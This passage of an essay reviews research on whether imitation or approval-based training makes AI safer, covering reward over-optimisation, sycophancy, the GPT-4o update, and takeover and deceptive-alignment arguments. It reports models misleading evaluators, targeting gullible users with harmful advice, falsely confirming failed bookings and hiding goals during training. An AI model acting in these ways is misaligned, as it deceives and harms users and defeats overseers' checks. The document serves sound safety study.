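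Another reader pointed out that ten years earlier, the same argument might have convinced people that no model would ever complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, because such tasks involve getting to know unfamiliar code. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning for a model that has read billions of lines of code, since it can combine things it already knows. He may be right, but this makes his claim harder to test, because he can attribute almost any success to earlier training. An experiment that removes a subject from the training data would avoid this problem.

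A very small experiment provides some evidence that imitation can teach a simple learning rule that works for longer than the training examples. One reader trained a small network with a running memory to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples were 50 steps long, and the network reportedly kept learning successfully up to step 100. However, this rule needs little more than a count and an average for each machine, so the result provides very little evidence about whether imitation can teach a model to form new concepts.

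Researchers have published experiments with larger claims for models that imitate the learning histories of other programs. Byrnes asked for a case where the imitator scored higher than it had ever seen its teacher score on the same task. A reader offered one, then withdrew it after realising the teacher's training had probably continued beyond the part shown in the graph. The reader still thought some of these imitators could learn tasks quite different from those in their training.

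The best reply accepts that fixed weights are a problem. Developers would instead build a system that keeps updating its weights while in use. Imitation training would select, from many possible update rules, the one that makes the system learn most like the person. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, and the reader who proposed it agreed that the system would need a very good method of continual learning to begin with. Imitation could adjust that method to resemble a person's, but would not create it.

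Developers could also keep retraining a model on its own successful work. Byrnes would credit any lasting improvement to the program that collects the data and updates the weights. But he doesn't believe a closed system of language models could develop useful new concepts and build them into its own weights this way. On either approach, imitation can determine what the system learns to do, but its ability to keep learning comes from something else.

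The objection gives no reason to prefer approval over imitation, because it applies equally to a model that learned from ratings and then had its weights frozen. Another reader noted that a transformer with fixed weights has the same limit on successive steps whether it was trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning, and Byrnes extends his claim to models trained on outcome reward. For amplification, the objection matters most for problems that require years of learning that nobody can divide into short questions.

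## What goes wrong when approval is maximised

Training on ratings can produce results that nobody demonstrated, including bad ones that score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator approves of it, and what score it earns in training.

Maximising approval can go wrong in several ways. The reward model, which predicts human ratings, may give a high score to an answer that people would reject. People may approve of an answer that is false or bad for them. The system may also learn to influence people's judgement, so that they approve of answers whose flaws they would otherwise have noticed. Predicting human ratings more accurately would help only with the first problem.

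### When the reward model is wrong about people

A reward model can be accurate about the ordinary answers it learned from and badly wrong about unusual ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. Two of them each make up 49 per cent of a system's output, and the reward model ranks these two correctly. The third is the worst answer and makes up only 2 per cent, but it gets the highest score because of an irrelevant feature. The reward model looks informative on typical output, but a system trained hard enough to maximise its score will mostly give the worst answer.

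Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models to predict those picks. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and used the large one to check the results.

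The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and a and b depend on the reward model. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The gain in quality peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the whole gain has gone, though getting there would take some 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with b ln d in place of bd. The researchers had settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

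Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but it did not exploit the reward model's errors any more.

The fall in quality comes from errors that favour a particular kind of answer. Random errors alone wouldn't explain it. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise, training would favour some answers that scored well by luck, but under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, quality would still rise with the score. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the reward model's accuracy matters most among the best answers, because training concentrates there.

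In Gao's experiment, a large reward model, not people, scored the answers. That model made errors too, so the peak marks the point where the two models' scores began to diverge, and real people's ratings might have started to fall earlier or later.

More recent cases show what the errors can look like. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising to raise its score, and the training run collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training score climbed while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The standard was correctness rather than human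 opinion, so the case doesn't show whether the answers would have fooled a lawyer.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods.

One remedy is to have people rate the new answers and retrain the reward model on their ratings. Raters who see a page of needless apologies can mark it down. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such retraining slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the one before.

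### When people prefer the worse answer

New ratings can't correct a fault that the raters share. The best-studied example is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, studied it in five assistants and examined a set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), evaluators were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against models of these preferences sometimes reduced truthfulness in favour of agreement.

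Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference like this changes a model's behaviour. When a prompt contains a false belief, some possible replies agree with it and others correct it. Weak optimisation makes agreement more common if the agreeing replies score higher on average, but under strong optimisation the few highest-scoring replies can matter more than the average.

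In a hypothetical case, a model agrees with the user in half its replies and corrects them in the other half. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the rest are charming enough to score 3, so agreeing replies average only 0.3. Training under the KL-penalised objective with β at 2 reduces agreement from 50 to 45 per cent. With β at 0.5, which weakens the penalty, agreement instead rises to 85 per cent, and nearly all the agreeing replies are charming ones. A developer who tested only the stronger penalty would have concluded that the ratings discouraged sycophancy.

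The effect is small if the model already gives nearly everyone the same kind of reply, because training then has little variation to select from. In the experiments, though, replies that agreed with the user often scored higher, and this difference shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up tried.

One response is to rate honesty as well as appeal. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that lowers the score of replies that agree with the user, by just enough to stop training from making sycophancy more common. This changes the ordinary result of training as little as possible. But someone has to identify the prompts that contain false beliefs, and the penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model had already learned by imitation.

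### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company believes caused the problem. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably made the shift larger because they sometimes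 favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The pre-release tests had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and the standard automated tests looked good. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

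This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer even when the developer has plenty of it. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### How often models take the user's side

More recent studies still find that models side with users more than people do. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites research in which models affirmed users' actions 49 to 51 per cent more often than humans did. It also cites other research in which models switched from their first answer to the user's 58 per cent of the time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems advising on personal conflicts endorsed users' conduct more often than people did, even when it was unsafe or unethical.

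How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the test. SycEval measures whether a model gives in to a user's factual claims, while ELEPHANT measures whether it protects the user's self-image. They have ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

Some measures of sycophancy also count a polite tone as sycophantic. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested replies to people on Reddit who had described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The researchers rewrote human replies to sound more receptive without changing their conclusions, and the replies' sycophancy scores went up. Part of the reported gap in sycophancy between models and people may therefore be a difference in tone. A stricter test presents the same conflict from each side in turn and checks whether the model tells both parties they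 were right, which is a contradiction whatever the tone.

### Is approval to blame for sycophancy?

If base models are already sycophantic, imitation is partly the cause, but the evidence is mixed. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A writer known as nostalgebraist then ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

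In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) think the two sides were partly measuring different things. They tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. In one test, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much more probable B became. Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Much of this was priming, since just mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor's suggestion.

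In another test, the model answered first and the user then objected, without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The three base models that could do this test mostly kept their correct answers. Released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most firmly held ones. This tendency to give way was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

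Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to track sycophancy in three families of open models through training. The table shows the average percentage of sycophantic responses across the families.

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure (SycEval) | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
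| Agrees with the user's opinion (Perez) | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protects the user's self-image (ELEPHANT) | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The large rise on ELEPHANT came with fine-tuning, which is still imitation. Unlike Yao's base models, the models tested in SycEval often gave up correct answers, perhaps because its users support their objections with arguments and citations.

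These results count against the view that sycophancy enters a model mainly through ratings, but they don't rule out approval as a cause. Other AI models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so the new models may have imitated sycophancy that came from ratings. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training text activated a pattern inside the models associated with sycophancy. In all three model families, preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones. The preference data therefore did favour sycophancy, as Shapira's theory requires, but fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. All of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none was trained on thumbs-up ratings from millions of users.

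### When the model misleads its evaluators

Sycophancy works on people who like to hear that they are right. Wen and colleagues instead tested people who were trying to find the truth, and paid them more when they found it.

In one task, a language model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Some versions were trained with a reward model built from evaluations of similar arguments, and others with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. In a second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. These evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

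The researchers then had people judge the answers given before and after RLHF to 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question about a passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
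|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. After a model was trained with the task-specific reward model, readers judged its answers less accurately than random guessing would have. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become careless.

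Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. The trained version also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests. Many incorrect programs passed all of these tests, although the model had no access to them.

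The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often, which supports the reply that better-informed raters would solve much of the problem. But the evaluations behind the task-specific reward model came from people with no time limit who were told to do their best, and training on them still produced a model that misled readers. Giving raters more time evidently does not make up for their not knowing the answer.

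Nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models or a direct rebuttal. The result comes from small models and evaluators who had little time, so the error rates may not carry over to current assistants judged by expert raters. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model acted as a therapist. Most of its users rewarded sound advice, but a few gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from the descriptions it received and gave harmful encouragement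 only to them.

In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a third setting, users asked for advice about something harmful, acted on it and then rated the rest of the conversation according to how they felt. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead. MONA would stop the later ratings from rewarding that advice, but it would not help with the therapist, because a single reply earned the thumbs-up.

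The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, which improved the models' scores on public safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. The second was to have another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and talked users out of the trip instead. A rater who rewards honesty can only reward what looks honest, and casting doubt on a holiday looks more honest than falsely confirming a booking.

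Models trained on feedback that could be manipulated often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, there was no difference in scores. A test that averages over typical users will miss behaviour that only a few of them encounter.

Language models played all the users, and some of the user descriptions said that the person was gullible. The targeting still appeared when the researchers removed that hint, and larger models also learned harmful behaviour. But the experiment didn't measure how many real people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues also expect paid raters to be harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It can learn what fools raters on average, as Wen's models did, but it can't pick out the gullible ones.

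### Cheating on automatic scores

Some of the cheating that people blame on RLHF involves no human approval. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an automatic search for better prompts in which a program scored a model's stated reasons by counting words. A new prompt raised that score from 23 to 80 per cent by getting the model to copy the expected vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

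Wen's programming experiment is a borderline example of maximising approval. During training, the model exploited two automatic tests, which is a failure of outcome reward, though the researchers had chosen those tests to resemble human checking. The evidence about approval comes from the students who later judged the programs.

Outcome reward may even affect sycophancy. In Yang's study, OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. The study doesn't establish why.

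## Whether a highly capable imitator of humans would be safe

A system trained only to predict people has no rater to please, so the failures that come from maximising approval are not a direct reason to fear it. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the most detailed case that such a system would stay safe even if it became extremely capable. Michael Cohen is the researcher who defended imitation against Christiano's block-stacking example, and Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind.

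### The argument from human history

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so it probably won't do this. Cohen and Hutter add that training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, which is a safe target. They therefore think anyone who predicts disaster should justify every step in their account of how it would happen.

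The conclusion covers only extinction that follows a takeover, not fraud or a tyranny that keeps its subjects alive. It also covers only systems whose training stops at imitation, so it doesn't show that today's assistants, which have had further training on ratings or outcomes, are safe. Cohen and Hutter think long-term planning agents are a serious danger, including those trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat imitators separately. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty for moving away from a predictive model can't be relied on to control an advanced agent. If Byrnes is right that imitation can't teach continual learning, a system that does years of original research would need something besides imitation, so the argument wouldn't cover it either.

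One reader who agreed with the conclusion thought the appeal to history was weak. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show how people would behave if they could. Another reader replied that people normally gain power gradually and that most would lose interest well before world domination. For example, someone given 10 million dollars would probably invest it safely instead of taking risks to reach 10 trillion. The first reader doubted this and said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. He expected imitators to be safe because they would not become powerful enough to be dangerous, rather than because they would have human motives.

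A comment in Dai and Shah's discussion suggests a partial answer. Greater capability makes a person better at achieving their own aims, but it should only make an imitator better at predicting the same ordinary person. This difference helps as long as we know how an ordinary person behaves in the imitator's situation.

The premise that an advanced system will "imitate humans well" also needs care, because training measures average accuracy. Suppose one in a million of a model's replies is something no person would say, and the rest match people perfectly. Its average loss is one millionth of a nat above the minimum, which no developer could detect. Over a billion replies, it would give about a thousand inhuman ones. If these errors are random, nearly all will be harmless nonsense, since a random error is very unlikely to amount to a plan for taking over the world. The danger would come from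 something in the system that made the errors systematic or controlled when they occurred. Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer describe a way this could happen.

### A planner inside the predictor

The oldest of these objections comes from Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which discusses an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, rather than an imitator of humans. People had suggested that an oracle would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it would need them to decide how to think, for example which information to acquire and which problem-solving methods to use. He thought any process powerful enough to do this well would be frightening unless it shared human values.

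Cohen and Hutter restate the argument as it applies to imitators. In their version, predicting a person very accurately sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and the subroutine that decides must aim for an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of humanity and its resources. The subroutine would recognise this and try to take control.

In the business-plan example, the subroutine might choose between analysing the market and working out the writer's mood. Cohen and Hutter note that its goal is very short-term, because nothing that happens after the prediction matters to it. Their main reply is that the subroutine has little reason to take seriously the possibility that its choices affect the outside world. All of its experience fits two accounts. On the first, its choices affect only the rest of the calculation that produces the prediction. On the second,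 they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both accounts fit because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before the calculation ended, but the first is much simpler.

Predicting people well arguably requires knowing a great deal about Earth, including its computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this knowledge covers only what those computers actually do. A planner comparing its options also needs to know what would happen if it chose differently, which a description of Earth does not include. Adding that information requires a rule that connects each possible choice to the state of a particular machine, which makes the description more complicated. They accept that a calculation could in principle affect the outside world by making the hardware misbehave. But engineers build computers to prevent this, and a subroutine that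 assumes no outside effects would not search for any.

This reply is fairly convincing for a model trained on a fixed set of recordings, where its predictions can't change the text it sees next. It is less convincing if developers keep retraining the model on conversations in which people responded to its earlier outputs, because those conversations show its outputs affecting the world. The reply also depends on which beliefs are simplest for a neural network to learn, and Cohen and Hutter present no experiment on that.

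Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or planning must contain the ability to do them. Cohen and Hutter consider the further claim that the planning subroutine would then discover that it should take control of humanity. They object that the subroutine would plan as people do, with moderate effort, and that finding a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, if an imitator has to predict how someone would arrange to manufacture computers, the subroutine may work out which emails to send without sending them.

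In that sentence, Yudkowsky claims only that the imitator has the ability, which Cohen and Hutter don't dispute. The ability still matters because of what people may do with the system afterwards. If developers connect the imitator to an email account, it sends the emails it predicts. A prompt can make it predict someone with different aims, and later training on rewards can direct its planning ability towards goals that no person in the data had.

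### Learning to plan without human limits

An imitator might also learn to plan slightly differently from people. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that because human decisions come partly from planning, a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn a good approximation to the way people plan. The approximation won't be exact, and a small error could be dangerous. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, or has desires that can be satisfied, but the system learns a version of the planning process without those limits.

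Krueger listed several reasons why this might not matter. For instance, small errors in the imitation might be harmless, and developers might be able to restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan. He said he was very uncertain how serious the problem was. Cohen and Hutter answer a bolder version of the argument, which holds that "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", and that the optimal way to accomplish almost anything is to take control of everything first.

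They reply that people plainly don't behave like this, so the data would soon rule the idea out. Suppose a predictor initially assigns the optimal planner about 1,000 times the probability of the human one, because it takes ten fewer bits to describe. Suppose also that each ordinary human decision in the data has a probability of 50 per cent under the human planner and 1 per cent under the optimal planner. Each decision then shifts the odds by a factor of 50, so two are enough to outweigh the optimal planner's initial advantage. After ten, the odds favour the human planner by nearly a hundred trillion to one.

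The predictor could model people as planning optimally in a few situations and with ordinary human ability in the rest. Cohen and Hutter point out that this model is more complicated than one in which people always plan with human ability, because it has to specify the exceptions. Developers also couldn't easily build a dataset of only optimal actions, because people can't tell which actions are optimal.

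Evidence can't distinguish between two planners that would make the same decisions. A person booking a train does much the same thing whether they are planning for next week or for the next million years. Cohen and Hutter think an optimal planner would behave differently, because it would take over the world to make sure of getting the train. But an optimal planner with only human abilities might conclude that it couldn't take over the world, and book the ticket instead. However, people also pass up advantages they could easily gain. They leave savings in low-interest accounts and stop work for dinner. A predictor therefore has plenty of evidence that people are not tireless optimisers, but much less evidence about what they would do with far more power.

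Krueger and Cohen had discussed this in 2019. Cohen argued that the data would eliminate dangerous planners. Krueger called this a very good argument but was still deciding how conclusive it was. He suspected that neural networks learn through occasional sudden insights and, between these, memorise examples that don't fit. A network might discover planning in general before it learned the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and be dangerous in the meantime.

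Cohen and Hutter say that an advanced learning algorithm will correct a nearly right explanation when a small change makes it fit better. Their reply addresses the result of training, not Krueger's worry about what happens during it. But during training, developers normally just score the network's predictions of recorded text and don't have to let it act. The dangerous period would matter only if they released the system too early or the planner found a way to persist through the rest of its training.

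### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) described how a planner with a goal of its own might survive training by performing well only so that developers leave that goal unchanged. The paper called this deceptive alignment. It requires a system that has a goal extending beyond the next update, can represent the fact that it is in training, and predicts that training will end.

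If an imitator contained a subroutine with its own goal, the subroutine would predict people accurately throughout training, then pursue that goal once people relied on the system. Its predictions on the training data would be as good as an honest imitator's, so comparing their losses would not reveal the difference. Its errors would occur when they were most useful to it, unlike the random errors in the one-in-a-million example.

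Hubinger and colleagues argued only that deceptive alignment could happen. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 examples involve reinforcement learning, although Hubinger believes the argument applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a subroutine in an imitator would form the beliefs that deceptive alignment requires. The subroutine exists only because it helps the network make accurate predictions, which doesn't require it to model the world as continuing after the next update, or even to represent which part of the world it is. Existing planning programs appear to work well without representing which part of the world they are.

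This point is weaker for language models than for imitators in general. Human text contains a great deal about how developers train, test and release AI systems, and a model has to learn those facts to predict that text well. But deceptive alignment also requires some part of the model to have goals about what happens after training, and learning these facts doesn't give it such goals.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that the deceptive subroutine could not protect itself from training. The network must contain a component that works out what a human would do. During training, the subroutine's only useful function is to approve that component's answer, which requires no intelligence. Each update adjusts the network's parameters towards better predictions, so training should gradually put the subroutine's parameters to better use and destroy its plan.

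Sharing parameters between the two components might not preserve the plan. If a network learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings, and developers then train it only on pictures, its ability to identify artists will fade as the parameters adapt to pictures. Cohen and Hutter expect the same to happen to a plan that has no use in training, but they admit that their argument is not conclusive, because the outcome depends on how the network is built.

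It is unclear how quickly the plan would fade. If the subroutine approves every answer in training, some of its parameters may affect only what it does later. Small changes to those parameters don't alter the training loss, so they would stay the same until training repurposed them, which might take a long time in a very large network.

A better reason for doubt is that the subroutine contributes nothing to accuracy, so it is hard to see why prediction training would create it. Hubinger himself came to a fairly similar view of pure predictors. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), he, Jermyn and colleagues judged that pretraining on text was relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, and hoped that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could deal with the remaining risk.

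### Manipulated predictions and dangerous stories

Christiano's 2016 objection concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation for its data and favours the shortest. Some short programs describe entire universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realise that someone elsewhere could be using their universe to make predictions. They could make the predictions correct for a long time, then insert a well-timed mistake that served their own interests. Christiano thinks it is possible but not likely that this applies to the systems people will build.

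Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to select our world from all the worlds they might want to influence. An explanation that selects our world in the same way but leaves out the beings is simpler, so a predictor should give it more weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the objection, but who guesses that the ideal predictor would probably be safe in practice because so many things would have to go right for the beings. Nobody can run that predictor, and the objection may not apply to approximations of it.

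In Cohen and Hutter's summary of the idea behind Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a model infers that its recent actions are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then predicts how such stories usually continue and acts accordingly. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

Cohen and Hutter think it would not happen by default, since the model's data comes from humans on Earth. Someone could deliberately cause it with a suitable prompt. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world and can only describe a character doing it, so the world would still be safe if the author's sentences controlled an internet-connected computer.

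This is a good reply to a prediction of extinction, but human authors do know how to do lesser harm. Human text includes the words of swindlers and blackmailers, many of whom understand their methods well. An accurate imitator can reproduce those methods, and a malicious user can prompt it to do so.

### Predicting what an AI would write

The reply to Branwen also assumes that the imitator is predicting a human, but many prompts for chat assistants present the next words as those of an AI. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictor to predict itself or another AI system, because the AI it predicts may not be safe. They compare this with a person trying to act as a malicious superintelligence would, whom nobody should trust despite their being only human. They recommend asking the predictor for work by humans in a world without AI.

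Getting useful work this way is difficult. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented it as the title of a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote a report that at least claimed to contain a solution. The model seemed to treat the title as evidence of what kind of document would probably follow.

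A user who wants research more advanced than anyone can do today could ask for an article from 2050. But a good predictor might predict that AI systems will write many of the articles in 2050, and some of those systems might be hostile. Asking for the same research in an article dated today could be worse, because such a huge breakthrough is so unlikely now that the predictor might attribute it to a strange cause, such as a hostile AI that had deceived everyone. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues thought the models of 2023 mostly avoided the problem because they wrote what a person of that time would imagine about the future. If a later model could accurately predict a superintelligence's writing, its output would not be limited by what human authors know.

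What people write about AI already affects the behaviour of models far less capable than this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

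These models are small, and we can infer little from their scores about whether a more capable one would carry out a long and harmful plan. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a predictor's behaviour as an AI depends partly on how its training text portrays AI systems, as we would expect if it imitates a character from that text. A model that behaves badly because its training text contains many badly behaved AI systems may be predicting that text very accurately, so better prediction would not make it safer, but developers can change the text it is trained on.

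### A great many copies of one person

If an imitator perfectly reproduced one decent, sensible person, developers could run thousands of copies, each much faster than a human thinks. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* treats this speed as an advantage, because a faithful simulation of a human could run faster as technology improves and do the work of a superhuman safety researcher. A commenter on Krueger's essay agreed that an imitation could be extremely fast but did not think it would be superintelligent in any deeper sense.

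Running many fast copies of an imitator can still make a rare event much more likely. If the person being imitated has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting something catastrophic in a year of work, we can reasonably ignore it. Ten thousand copies running at ten times human speed do 100,000 years of work every year. If the copies' chances are independent, the probability that at least one attempts a catastrophe within the year is almost 10 per cent.

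Identical copies are not independent, however, so they may all misread the same instruction or accept the same bad argument, and then act on it together. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Nobody has ever lived as one of ten thousand identical workers, so there are no recordings of how a person behaves in that position. The claim that no individual has taken over the world is also less reassuring when applied to a tireless workforce that could do the work of a large organisation.

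### An imitator that asks for help

In unfamiliar situations, an imitator can ask the human demonstrator what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner for settings that never restart, where one mistake can lead to completely different events. The learner deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator.

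Suppose two models of the demonstrator both fit all the learner's data but give different probabilities for the demonstrator's next action. The learner can use the lower of the two probabilities for each action.

| Choice | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Stop | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | 20% |

If either model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own. As long as one of the models is right, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. The demonstrator chooses in the other 20 per cent of cases, so an action's overall probability can exceed the demonstrator's by at most a fifth. If Model B is right, for instance, "continue" happens 72 per cent of the time (60 per cent plus a fifth of 60 per cent) instead of the demonstrator's 60 per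 cent.

These small increases can multiply over a long task, so the questions need to become rare quickly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that they do. The researchers also prove a limit on how likely the imitator is to cause an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The imitator is therefore relatively safe if a catastrophe would have been unlikely under the demonstrator.

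The proof assumes that the models the learner considers include the true description of the demonstrator, which is a strong assumption about a human. The demonstrator must also be available to answer, and the guarantee doesn't rule out a disaster that the demonstrator would be likely to cause. According to a summary of the later paper by Cohen and colleagues, the method is still computationally intractable and requires approximations.

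Another kind of agent asks a mentor for help but tries to earn reward, and makes pessimistic assumptions about what might go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) shows that such an agent eventually performs at least about as well as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. Its potential advantage over an imitator is that it could do significantly better than the mentor, but this has been proved only for a toy example.

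### Bengio's alternative to both targets

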